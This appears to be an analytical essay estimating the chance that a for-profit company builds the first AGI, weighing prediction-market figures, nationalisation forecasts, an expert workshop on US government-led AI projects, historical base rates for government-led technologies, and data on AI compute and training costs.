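Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gives forecasters a list of developers. Soon after it opened in August 2025, 61 forecasters put Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, at 34.6%, OpenAI at 21.2% and Anthropic at 18.2%. By June 2026, Anthropic had passed OpenAI. The figures shown that month beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed*, from 78 forecasters, were 33.1% for Alphabet, 26.4% for Anthropic (up from 17.7% in November 2025) and 21.6% for OpenAI. These figures all predate GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's share may well be higher now.

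The three companies together had 81% in June. The other 19% was split between two more named developers and "other". If companies accounted for about a third of that 19%, the total for all companies would be 87%, the same as on the for-profit question. The forecasts on the two Metaculus questions are therefore consistent, although many of the same people probably answered both.

Prediction markets offer a second opinion. In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a share serves as a rough probability. Traders on Manifold, a popular site of this kind, bet with play money. In one snapshot of Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, 60 traders had produced these prices:

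| Who reveals it first | Price |
|---|---|
| OpenAI or Microsoft | 29% |
| Google DeepMind | 24% |
| Anthropic | 12% |
| xAI or another Musk project | 10% |
| Another company | 10% |
| A government or group of governments | 9% |
| Meta | 6% |
| A university, independent researcher or nonprofit | 0.7% |

The market's rules help explain why companies add up to 91%. Government-funded work is credited to a private company if that company mainly carries it out, so the contractor scenario counts as for-profit. If nobody has built human-level AGI by 2030, the market will pay out on whoever has made the most progress, so each price is partly a bet on which laboratory will be ahead in 2029. That would tend to lower the price of a government project that starts late.

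In the last row's market, which lists OpenAI separately, traders give all other nonprofits, universities and independent researchers a combined chance of less than 1%. If Metaculus forecasters have similar views, nearly all of the 8–10% chance they give to a nonprofit is for OpenAI.

### How much depends on OpenAI

The June figures make it possible to work out how much the overall forecast depends on classifying OpenAI as for-profit. If the judge counted OpenAI as a nonprofit and nothing else, its 21.6% chance of being first would move from "yes" to "no":

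87% − 21.6% = 65.4%

If OpenAI were counted as a nonprofit, the chance that a for-profit company builds the first AGI would fall from about seven in eight to about two in three. Alphabet and Anthropic were each more likely than OpenAI to build AGI first, but it is much harder to argue that either is a nonprofit.

A forecaster should weight that loss by q, the chance that the judge counts OpenAI only as a nonprofit:

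P(for-profit) = 87% − (21.6% × q)

Setting q to 10% gives just under 85%. That seems about right for the Metaculus question, but not for a question about ultimate control.

This subtraction assumes that everyone behind the 87% treated OpenAI as for-profit, but some probably didn't. In mid-2025 Metaculus had the nonprofit question at 8%, and OpenAI's chance of being first was about 21% that August. If nearly all of the 8% was about OpenAI, forecasters were in effect giving a roughly one-in-three chance that a judge would call it a nonprofit. Some may have answered yes to both questions and so taken nothing off the for-profit figure. Others will have already lowered that figure, and subtracting the full 21.6 points would count their doubt twice. The true adjustment is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the formula gives. The October 2025 restructuring should have made forecasters more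 willing to call OpenAI for-profit, but the for-profit estimate didn't rise afterwards.

### Prices for nationalisation

The answer could become "no" through nationalisation, in which a government takes ownership of a company or its AI project. Forecasts of nationalisation differ widely.

| Event | Deadline | Probability | Forecasters or traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government takes control of any US AI company or project (Metaculus) | Before 2029 | 20% | 82 |
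| US government takes ownership or control of a major AI laboratory (Manifold) | Before 2029 | 23% | 9 |
| "Hard nationalization" of any frontier AI company (Manifold) | By January 2030 | 47% | 9 |
| A top US AI laboratory is nationalised (Manifold) | "By 2030" | 65% | 39 |
| "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company (Manifold) | By January 2030 | 78% | 9 |

The first two rows, from Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) and Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, agree fairly well. The 65% was the price in June 2026 in CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*, a copy of a Manifold market. That market stays open until 1 January 2031, so it may cover two more years than the first two. Two years would have to make an enormous difference, though. If there is a 23% chance before 2029 and a 65% chance before 2031,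 then a country that reached 2029 without nationalising a laboratory would have a 55% chance of doing so in the next two years:

(65 − 23) ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 55%

Somebody who expects AGI in 2029 might believe that. It is more likely that different people set the two prices without comparing them.

Definitions explain more of the spread. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has separate prices for "hard" and "soft" versions. The hard version requires the US government to own a majority of a company and its votes, or to control it comprehensively, for example by making its staff federal employees, approving its executives and classifying its research. The soft version requires only one listed control from each of any two of three categories (management, operations and finance). Permanent government liaisons with broad oversight powers would satisfy the management category,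 and cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's would satisfy the operations category. A company under both would still employ its own researchers and pay profits to its shareholders, so soft nationalisation could happen to every leading laboratory without changing whether a for-profit company builds the first AGI.

Very few people set these prices. Manifold's price for soft nationalisation was 78% in January 2025, with seven traders, and 78.6% in June 2026, with 12, on a page that CoinRithm had marked as stale. The price barely changed in 17 months of busy AI politics, which probably reflects a lack of trading more than a settled opinion. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) had a similar figure for soft nationalisation, 75%, but only three people had contributed to it.

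Play money makes mispricing last longer. Suppose a trader thinks the true chance of nationalisation is 20% when the market price is 65%. A share in "no" costs 35 and pays 100 if the trader is right, so its expected payout is 80. That gain of nearly 130% over four and a half years is about 20% a year, in a currency that can't buy real goods. A keen player can hope to do better by betting on a football match next week. Long waits are also a problem for real-money markets, but those markets at least attract people whose job is to find mistakes.

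The prices aren't always consistent with each other either. A list of related markets in Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* once showed a 42% chance that a top US laboratory would be nationalised by 2030, and only a 44% chance that the US or the UK would nationalise any frontier laboratory by 2035, even though the second question covered five more years and another country. Unclear wording adds noise. Another Manifold market, about the kind of company AGI will come from, defines AGI as a model that can solve any "human-complete" task. A trader who looked the term up found one offhand mention and a 2016 blog post, and still couldn't work out a definition.

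Betting markets put a much lower chance on the US government nationalising one particular company, SpaceX, by an early deadline of January 2027. The chance was about 11% in August 2025, according to a financial article on Webull, and had fallen to roughly 4% by July 2026. The article warns that trading in 2025 was thin, and a fall is normal as a deadline gets closer and nothing happens.

The 20% and 23% figures deserve the most weight, the first because 82 people contributed to it and the second mainly because it is close to the first. Even these overstate the effect on the for-profit question, because the government would have to act before AGI existed and take over the laboratory that was going to build it. If it took over one laboratory at random, the chance of picking the eventual winner might be a quarter or a third. A government would presumably aim for the leader, which makes the chance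 higher, but some takeovers would still come too late or pick the wrong company.

### The expert workshop

The most careful forecast comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, which in 2025 ran the workshop on US government projects. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that the organisers listed 82 candidates, invited 26 and ended up with 11 participants. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy whose previous employers included the Department of Defense, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies.

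They followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise. The organisers preferred IDEA because it doesn't require the group to reach a consensus, which would have given a false sense of certainty on a question this hard.

The workshop was held online and lasted three hours. After some training in how to express uncertainty as numbers, the participants went through the definitions, then made their forecasts alone and typed their reasons into an app. The organisers showed the group everyone's numbers and reasons under pseudonyms, along with their own data on past American technologies. A facilitator from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, led a discussion. Participants could change their answers throughout. The headline figure is the average of the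 11 final estimates.

Participants were asked to assume that AIR-10, the system that makes AI research ten times faster, first appeared in the United States by the end of 2035, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project had built and acquired it. A project counted as being in the United States if its main decision-makers were American or its results belonged to an American entity, even if its data centres were abroad.

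Under the study's strict definition of "government-led", the government had to control when training started and stopped and also end up with the model. The study gives two examples that don't count because each meets only half of this definition. In one, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can halt it, but never does, and the company deploys the model itself. In the other, a law requires the company to hand over a copy of any militarily important model, but officials play no part in training. A combination of the two could count, and the government wouldn't need to have the only copy.

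On average, the participants gave a 34% chance that the project would be government-led, and their average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. The organisers told each participant to give a range that would have a 90% chance of containing the answer of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information. So the participants thought that better information might reasonably lead someone to 15% or to 55%.

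The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. With only five experts, one person moving from 80% to 20% would close the gap, so it is weak evidence that people who have worked in government know how it behaves, or that they overestimate its importance. According to the study, superforecasters have beaten subject experts on questions about the next year or so, but there is little evidence about longer periods. That is a slight reason to lean towards the 28%.

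Participants' forecasts changed little on average after the discussion, and their first forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in their last ones (an R² of 0.9). Eight of the 11 raised their estimates in response to the historical data, in which government-led projects were more common than most of them had assumed. The average width of their intervals went from 48.9 points to 50.1, so they became no more certain. The organisers also tried three other statistical methods for combining the forecasts and got broadly similar results.

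The participants' reasons are more informative than the average. Three thought national security could push the government into a project, particularly if China seemed close to matching or overtaking the US. One pointed out that a congressional commission on China had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. Another mentioned that the government has long been involved in risky technology, though less so since the Cold War.

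Participants gave more reasons to expect a company, rather than the government, to build AIR-10. Four expected the government to support private companies and let them lead, either because of pro-market principles or because it lacks the expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within several years, too soon for a slow-moving government to have set anything up. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it. One doubted that the government would want to spend enough to compete, and one thought faster AI research might not catch officials' attention the way a later, more dramatic ability would.

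The case for a private developer therefore depends heavily on how soon AIR-10 arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the government could have built it first only by starting early and using companies' staff. If it arrives in 2035, there will have been two more presidential elections, and the government may have had time to recruit researchers and build its own laboratory. Congress is reluctant to pay for a frontier project now, but the study suggests that after a major security shock the government might outspend the whole industry.

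### Five ways the government could lead

The participants also divided the 34% among five forms of government-led project, which the organisers defined as non-overlapping. For seven of the 11 participants, the five numbers added up exactly to the overall forecast. Three were off by one point and one by eight, so nearly everyone seems to have understood the exercise.

| Form | Probability | Who does the work |
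|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | 14% | Two or more laboratories, private or public, in one coordinated project |
| Private contractor | 9% | One private laboratory that has agreed to a contract |
| Government laboratory | 4% | One government laboratory from start to finish |
| Nationalisation | 4% | A private laboratory at first, then a government one |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | One private laboratory acting under a legal order |

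The consortium came first largely because it would let the government avoid picking a winner. Four participants made this argument, noting that several companies are close to the frontier and that expertise is spread among them. A consortium might also need less money from Congress if the companies brought their own and the government mainly coordinated. One participant cited OpenAI's promise to "merge and assist", its charter commitment to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The consortium was also defined very broadly, as any project with two or more laboratories, whoever owned them, and two participants said that this alone made it more likely than the other options. The main practical objection was that people who have spent years competing with one another, and in some cases suing one another, may not work well together.

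A single contractor would be simpler to manage. The company would be trying to build AIR-10 anyway, so a contract would bring it money and perhaps some legal protection without changing its goal. A safety-minded company might accept to gain more say over the pace and the precautions, and any company might accept for fear of something more coercive later. But Congress can be slow to approve funds, a private laboratory would probably be easier to hack than a government one, and choosing one company would mean passing over its rivals. On the last point, one participant replied that the chosen company could hire the rivals' staff.

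Four participants said that government laboratories were far behind the companies in computing power and even further behind in talent. A government could overcome this by banning private AGI research and hiring the researchers who lost their jobs, or by nationalising a company before its final project began. The study's rules would count a company nationalised that early as a government laboratory, so the 4% for government laboratories includes some cases that would ordinarily be called nationalisation.

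The "nationalisation" row covers only transfers that happen in the middle of the project, so officials would have to recognise that a particular training run was heading for AIR-10 before it got there. Two participants thought the government was more likely to take over after seeing impressive results, which would be too late to count. Others mentioned public opinion, lobbying and the risk that employees would resign in protest. However, a sudden disaster could make the government want to act fast.

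Legal compulsion received the lowest estimate. Three participants saw little political support for it, and two pointed out that companies do not need to be forced to build something they are already trying to build. Five participants, unusually many for a single argument, said that compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI, because an order is quicker than a negotiation.

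Participants gave a 46% chance that the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency would control the project if it were government-led. The main alternative was the Department of Energy, which has more supercomputers and long experience of running laboratories with private partners. One participant noted that military control might exclude foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the staff at leading AI laboratories.

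### How much of the 34% leaves companies

Under most of the five forms, a project can be government-led and still have a for-profit developer, so the 34% for "government-led" doesn't limit companies' chance to 66%.

Under the contractor and compulsion forms, one private laboratory does the work from beginning to end. These two account for 12 of the 34 points. A consortium, with another 14, could consist entirely of for-profit companies, or it could include government laboratories or merge everyone into a new public body. Only the government laboratory and nationalisation, with 4 points each, clearly take the work out of companies. The highest possible figure for "for-profit" therefore depends on which forms the judge accepts:

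- If no government-led project counts as for-profit: 100% − 34% = 66%
- If contractors and compelled companies count: 66% + 9% + 3% = 78%
- If consortia count as well: 78% + 14% = 92%

These figures are upper limits because the 66% without government leadership also includes nonprofits, universities and open-source groups, and because a "private lab" in the study needn't be for-profit. The 92% also generously assumes that companies would do the decisive work in every consortium. On the other hand, the study might slightly undercount companies. It counts Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory as a government laboratory because the Department of Energy owns it, but a private partner operates it, so a judge who looked only at the researchers' employer might attribute its work to a company.

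The higher figures fit the Metaculus wording, "part of a for-profit corporation", better because a contractor's researchers still work for the company. The ceiling for that question is probably between 78% and 92%, depending on how a consortium would be organised. For the question of whether private owners will decide what happens to the first AGI, 66% is the better figure, because in all five forms the government controls the training and decides how to use its own copy of the model.

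The choice of ceiling also determines whether the workshop and Metaculus disagree. The workshop's figures cover only an American AIR-10, so suppose, purely for illustration, that the first AGI has an 80% chance of being American and that the figures apply if it is. With the 66% ceiling, the overall chance of a for-profit developer could be no higher than 73%, even if every foreign project that might get there first belonged to a company:

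(0.8 × 66%) + (0.2 × 100%) ≈ 73%

With the 92% ceiling, the limit is about 94%. So the workshop's 34% and Metaculus' 87% are compatible only if most government-led projects count as the work of companies.

Metaculus forecasters seem to have treated "company" and "government project" as alternatives, with the second meaning something like a state laboratory. Their July 2026 figures were 87% for a for-profit corporation and 11% for a government project, which add up to 98%. If they had given the contractor and consortium scenarios as much weight as the workshop did, and counted them under both answers, the total would have been well above 100%. On the narrower meaning of "government project", the Metaculus figure of 11% is close to the workshop's, which gave 8% to the forms that clearly take the work out of companies. Most of the apparent gap between Metaculus's 11% and the workshop's 34% would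 then come from projects that a government directs and a company carries out.

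## Who built earlier transformative technologies

Most of the workshop's participants raised their estimates after seeing how often the US government had led past innovations. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that AI is unlikely to follow the usual pattern of past technologies, but that knowing the pattern helps forecasters form a starting estimate and notice where AI departs from it.

Because AGI fits several reference classes, a forecaster also needs a way to combine them. In a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on when AGI might arrive, Tom Davidson listed several classes, drew a rough estimate from each, and weighted the estimates by how relevant each class seemed. He considered each argument fairly weak but thought that together they could narrow the range of reasonable answers. Forecasters can use the same method to estimate who will build AGI.

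### Thirty-five American innovations

Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney (*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*) compiled the workshop's dataset of 35 American innovations and applied the forecast's definition of "government-led" to them.

| Class | Where the cases came from | Government-led | Smallest count that gives this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | A list in a 2005 book on economic history | 40% | 2 of 5 |
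| Ambitious science and engineering projects | Davidson's list | 63% | 5 of 8 |
| Dual-use technologies | A list in a review of Canadian research policy | 57% | 4 of 7 |
| Megaprojects | A database of large projects, limited to those costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | 7 of 9 |
| Past AI developments | Epoch AI's database of notable models, filtered for importance | 23% | 3 of 13 |

The counts in the last column are inferred from the percentages, but they are plausible. They add up to 42, which fits 35 innovations if a few belong to more than one class. If they are right, recoding one megaproject would change that class's share by 11 percentage points.

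General-purpose technologies start with a lot of room for improvement and end up with many uses across the economy. Anderson-Samways and Delaney expected governments to be less likely to lead the development of such technologies, because private firms can profit from them. The book lists 24 of them, going back to the domestication of plants. Without the ancient and foreign ones, the list seems to include only the airplane, mass production, the computer, the internet and biotechnology. The 40% would then be two of these five, presumably the computer and the internet.

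The second class contains technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. Governments may be more willing than companies to pay for such work when success is uncertain. Davidson warns that his list favours fields that succeeded. This is a serious problem for estimating whether AGI will ever arrive, but a smaller one here, because asking who will build the first AGI assumes that somebody will.

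Dual-use technologies have both beneficial and harmful applications, particularly civilian and military ones. Anderson-Samways and Delaney took their cases from a list in *Governing ‘dual-use’ research in Canada* (Williams-Jones, Olivier and Smith, 2014), but removed chlorine gas, mustard gas and experiments on mousepox and bird flu because they weren't purely American. The list was made for people who regulate dangerous research and leans towards chemistry and biology, so it may not be a good sample of technologies with military uses.

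The megaproject threshold of 0.1% of GDP would be roughly $30 billion today. Few private projects have come close. Boeing's 747, a huge gamble for the company, cost about $760 million to develop, or 0.07% of American GDP in 1970. So governments led a high share of megaprojects partly because, for most of the twentieth century, hardly anyone else could pay for them.

For past AI developments, Anderson-Samways and Delaney used American models with more than 1,000 citations that the research group Epoch AI considered historically significant. They included this class because past private development may make future private development more likely. The citation rule favours openly published work, so it probably gives universities more weight than a list of today's strongest models would.

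A plain average of the five shares is 52%. The workshop's participants saw a figure of 59%, which came from an interactive tool that let them choose how much weight to give each class. The tool used a linear regression to estimate how much belonging to each class raises or lowers the chance that a project is government-led, then used those estimates to predict the outcome for AIR-10. An innovation in three classes counts three times in the average but only once in the regression. The 59% prediction was made with every weight set to 1 and has a 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

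That interval rules out little, since it includes both the workshop's final 34% and the view that government leadership is very likely. Participants who said which class had changed their minds mentioned megaprojects three times, dual-use technologies twice and ambitious science projects once. None mentioned past AI developments, but they were explaining why they had raised their estimates, and that class would have given them little reason to.

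The most common forms of government-led project in the data were consortia and private contracts. None of the 35 innovations involved nationalisation. Averaging the five classes suggests that the military or an intelligence agency would control 77% of government-led projects. Participants estimated 46%, but they hadn't seen the 77% figure because the organisers didn't calculate it in time.

### A longer list, with a lower answer

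A second dataset gives a much lower figure, although it isn't fully independent of the first. Another researcher adapted an earlier, unpublished list of important technologies by Anderson-Samways to estimate how often the US government controlled the outcome. The list covers 1886 to 2023 and draws on three of the same classes: general-purpose, ambitious and dual-use technologies. It has 27.5 entries, presumably because one counts as half.

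| Group | Technologies | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| War or cold war | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peace | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Lower cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

"Control" here means that the government could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. Some technologies are counted in fractions because several groups developed them under different arrangements. The digital computer, for example, counts as one-third under US government control.

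The wartime group covers the two world wars and the Cold War, so the comparison is mostly between the years from 1914 to about 1990 and the years before and after. Other differences between those periods could also explain the gap. War is still the most likely explanation, since many of the government's wartime projects had an obvious military purpose.

The researcher also estimated what a new cold war with China would mean for AGI. In this scenario, the 35% rate applies for ten years. After that, 30% of years are cold-war years, which gives a rate of 23.8%. A Metaculus forecast at the time implied a 56% chance of AGI within the decade:

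(0.56 × 35%) + (0.44 × 23.8%) ≈ 30%

The same calculation for a peaceful decade gave 20%. Forecasters now expect AGI sooner, which brings the cold-war figure closer to 35%. If the chance of AGI within the decade were 90%, the cold-war figure would be about 34%.

High-cost innovations are those that would cost at least $1 billion today if they took up the same share of the economy. Only spending by the group that completed the technology counts. The early computer network ARPANET, at about $675 million, just missed the cut. Because AGI will probably be expensive, the researcher suggested giving each high-cost case three times the weight of the others. The eight cases then count as 24, and the three under government control count as nine:

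(9 + 4.7) ÷ (24 + 19.5) ≈ 31%

The extra weight therefore raises the overall figure by only about three points. Even excluding every cheaper technology from this dataset would give a figure of at most 38%, based on three projects out of eight.

The dataset shows no clear decline in government control since the days of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon programme, though with so few cases a moderate decline would be easy to miss. America's share of research spending among seven large economies fell from about 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020. This is a reason to expect somewhat fewer American innovations of any kind, but it is only weak evidence about whether the government or a company would lead them.

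Contractors completed only 1.67 of the 7.7 government-controlled innovations, or 22%. People working primarily for the government completed the rest. This seems to conflict with the first dataset, in which private contracts were one of the two most common forms, partly because the second dataset counts everyone on the Manhattan Project as a government employee, whoever paid their wages.

### Why the two datasets disagree

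Much of the gap between 59% and 28% comes from geography. The first dataset contains only American innovations, while the second includes foreign ones such as the automobile, which the US government had little chance of controlling. Suppose, for illustration, that nine of the 27.5 technologies were foreign and that the US government controlled none of them. Removing them would raise the share from 28% to about 42%:

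7.7 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 42%

The first dataset's 59% is the chance of government leadership if AGI is American, whereas the 28% is the chance of US government control wherever AGI appears. With an 80% chance of an American AGI, the 59% becomes an overall chance of about 47%, still well above 28%.

The second dataset also leaves out megaprojects and past AI developments, the classes with the highest and lowest shares. Surprisingly, it also omits the gene-editing method CRISPR and the F-35 fighter, a multinational programme that cost many billions of dollars. The first dataset excluded CRISPR too, but that was because its development wasn't purely American.

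The definitions of control also affect which projects count as government-led. Under the first dataset's rule, a government leads a project if it can start or stop it and receives the result, even if a contractor makes nearly all the technical decisions. The second dataset's rule would give that government less credit if it held less than half of the decision-making power. A government that directed the research but never acquired the product could count under the second rule but not the first.

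When the second dataset appeared online, a commenter objected that it applied the idea of control badly. The airplane scored zero, for example, even though Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were all working for the US government during the Second World War. The researcher replied that the score referred to the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation when they invented it. The commenter answered that by this logic AI could never be government-controlled either, because Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt had already invented neural networks with little government involvement. (Rosenblatt is a poor example, since the US Navy funded his work.)

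The commenter is right that the choice of stage can determine the answer. The researcher accepted that the dataset was inconsistent, but defended mixing stages because nobody knows whether the crucial step towards AGI will be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods. A better dataset would include a score for government control at each stage and a weight for each stage. For AGI, the invention and the expensive scaling-up may happen together in one very large training run. If so, the airplanes of 1903 and 1943 are both poor guides to who will be in charge.

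The commenter also questioned the human genome's score of zero, because the US government had started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. The researcher didn't defend that score specifically, but argued that the labels were reasonable on average and that most came from Anderson-Samways's original research. The first dataset excluded the project because it was international.

A third complaint was that the list seemed arbitrary. It included both nanotechnology, which is a whole field, and a single technique for extending the range of hosts a virus can infect. It also included the standard model of particle physics but not relativity, quantum mechanics or neural networks. The researcher partly shared this concern and said that most omissions were due to lack of time. These objections are good reasons not to care whether the base rate is 28% or 31%, but they don't undermine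 the broader finding that the US government controlled a substantial minority of the technologies on the list.

### What "not government" includes

If the US government controlled 28% of important technologies, the other 72% includes the work of universities, nonprofits, foreign governments and lone inventors as well as companies. Each of the eight technologies below appears in at least one of the two datasets. The last column classifies each technology mainly by who employed the people who first made it work, and then by who directed those people.

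| Technology | Who did the work | Who paid | Type of developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile (1886) | Karl Benz, at his engine company | The company | Company |
| Airplane (1903) | The Wright brothers | Their bicycle business | Company, loosely |
| Electronic computer (1940s) | University of Pennsylvania, among others | US Army, among others | Mixed |
| Atomic bomb (1945) | Army staff, universities and industrial contractors | US government | Government |
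| Laser (1960) | Hughes Research Laboratories | The company | Company |
| ARPANET (1969) | Bolt Beranek and Newman, with several universities | US Department of Defense | Mixed |
| Synthetic poliovirus (2002) | State University of New York at Stony Brook | US Department of Defense | University |
| Synthetic bacterial genome (2010) | J. Craig Venter Institute | Mainly Synthetic Genomics, a company | Nonprofit |

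The automobile is the simplest case, because Benz developed it inside a business that hoped to sell it. The airplane is less clear. The Wrights had a business, but they did the research themselves and didn't form an aircraft company until 1909, so their work might not strictly count as "part of a for-profit corporation". The US War Department had backed a rival, Samuel Langley, with $50,000, but his machine crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew.

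Several machines have a claim to be the first electronic computer. The British Post Office built Colossus for the government's codebreakers, and engineers at the University of Pennsylvania then built ENIAC on a US Army contract. No company led either project, though companies later dominated the industry.

The atomic bomb counts as a government project because the Army controlled the whole programme and owned the result, but many of the people who worked on it had other employers. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of one dollar. The Manhattan Project would count as mixed if the only test were the legal form of the employer.

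A defence agency set the goal for ARPANET and funded it, a for-profit company built the machines that routed the messages, and universities ran the first sites. A similar AGI project would fit two of Metaculus's categories.

The laser, like OpenAI, involved both a company and a nonprofit. Theodore Maiman built the first laser at a laboratory of Hughes Aircraft, a defence contractor, using the company's own money, while a competing firm had a military contract worth almost $1 million. Since 1953, Hughes Aircraft had belonged to a charity, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose sole trustee was Howard Hughes. Few people would say that the charity invented the laser. The case supports classifying OpenAI by the company that employs its researchers, at least where the nonprofit's role is mainly ownership.

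In the two biological cases, the score for government control does not show what type of organization built the technology. The second dataset rates the synthetic poliovirus as fully under US government control, although a university team made it. It gives the bacterial genome a score of zero, but a nonprofit institute made it, so a zero does not always mean that a company built the technology.

Only three of these eight technologies came from companies, and one of those is doubtful. The eight are a selection of well-known or instructive cases, so three in eight isn't a base rate. They do show that 72% is too high an estimate of the for-profit share in the second dataset. Universities and small nonprofits could compete when the decisive work needed a few people and modest equipment. They are much less likely to be able to compete on AGI if it needs spending on today's scale.

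### Megaproject or next AI model?

The choice of reference class can matter more than anything in the data. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are more about the history and future of technological change than about the technology itself. Similarly, two people could agree about every current model and still start from 78% or 23% when estimating who will build AGI, depending on whether they think of it as a megaproject or as the next important AI system.

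AGI may need spending on a national scale, and governments have usually led projects that large. It would also have obvious military value, as the atomic bomb did. But governments led most megaprojects because companies couldn't afford them or saw no way to earn the money back. Neither reason applies well to AI, since companies are already funding its development and customers are buying it.

Companies can also do most of the work on a megaproject. According to NYU Stern, two competing companies received charters to build America's transcontinental railroad. More recently, firms such as Lockheed have developed fighter aircraft with the government as the customer. So even if AGI is a megaproject, the 78% is a much better guide to who will direct it than to who will employ the researchers.

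Past AI developments are closer to AGI in most of the ways that affect who builds them, since they require the same skills and often come from the same organisations. One workshop participant also noted that government laboratories have rarely been at the frontier of information technology. However, earlier AI systems were comparatively cheap and gave governments little reason to intervene. Governments might respond very differently to a system that could speed up weapons research or AI research itself.

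RAND examined how nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering were governed, and concluded that none was a perfect analogue for AI. A forecaster can use both classes instead of choosing one. If w is the weight on megaprojects and the rest goes to past AI developments, the chance of a government-led project is:

(78% × w) + (23% × (1 − w))

Equal weights give about 50%. Weighting megaprojects at 20% gives 34%, the same as the workshop's final estimate. Something near that seems reasonable if AGI arrives within a few years, because the companies already have the staff and the computers. A longer wait, or a serious confrontation with China, would justify more weight on megaprojects.

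## Who can pay for the strongest models

In AI, unlike in most past megaprojects, companies spend far more than governments, universities or charities do, and they make nearly all of the leading models.

### Models and computers

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies alone made 87 (92%), universities alone made one, and the two together made five. The remaining two are listed under "other". The report has no separate category for governments, so a model made by a government laboratory alone would presumably count as "other". However, one of those two may be from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which had one notable model that year.

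Epoch AI's researchers choose the models by hand, based on advances in the state of the art, historical significance or many citations, and Stanford HAI cautions that the list is not a census. It wouldn't include secret government models or companies' unreleased ones. The count also gives a laboratory's flagship the same weight as a modest model that academics cite a lot. Flagships matter most for predicting who will build the first AGI, and 92% probably understates companies' lead in flagships. OpenAI (19 models), Google (12), Alibaba (11) and Anthropic (7) together made about half the models on the list.

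Universities used to do better at building notable models. From 2014 to 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua University each helped build 26 of them, twice as many as Anthropic, which was founded only in 2021.

Ownership of the computers has also shifted toward companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems, each of which, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. Companies' share of these systems' total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 AI chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and was more than 50 times as powerful.

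The dataset relies on public information, so it covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is still representative. If anything, the public sector's true share may be lower than they found, because national laboratories usually announce their supercomputers, while Google, for example, discloses very little about where it uses its own chips.

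Epoch AI estimates that total private capacity has grown 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold. If both rates had continued since March 2025, the public share would now be about 11%.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies rent out much of what they own, and OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on rented machines as they grew. A nonprofit therefore doesn't need to own a data centre to train a frontier model, but it does need enough money to rent the computing power.

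### The price of staying at the frontier

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of a training run as the cost of electricity plus the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up. By this method, GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train, and the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that trend continued from GPT-4's release in March 2023, such a run would cost about $1 billion at the end of 2026.

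A few universities and many governments could afford to spend a billion dollars. But besides the final training run, a frontier developer must pay for computers for experiments, failed runs and serving customers, whose payments help fund the next model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 at about $50 billion.

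The companies that build the data centres spend more still. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front, by an estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Forecasts of total capital spending in 2026 depend mostly on which companies they include:

| Companies | Capital spending in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon | $720–740 billion | The companies' own forecasts |
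| The same four and Oracle | $770 billion | Epoch AI's projection |
| Those five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | TrendForce, a market research firm |

The first figure comes from EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026), the second from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the third from Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. TrendForce expects another large rise next year, as the last title suggests.

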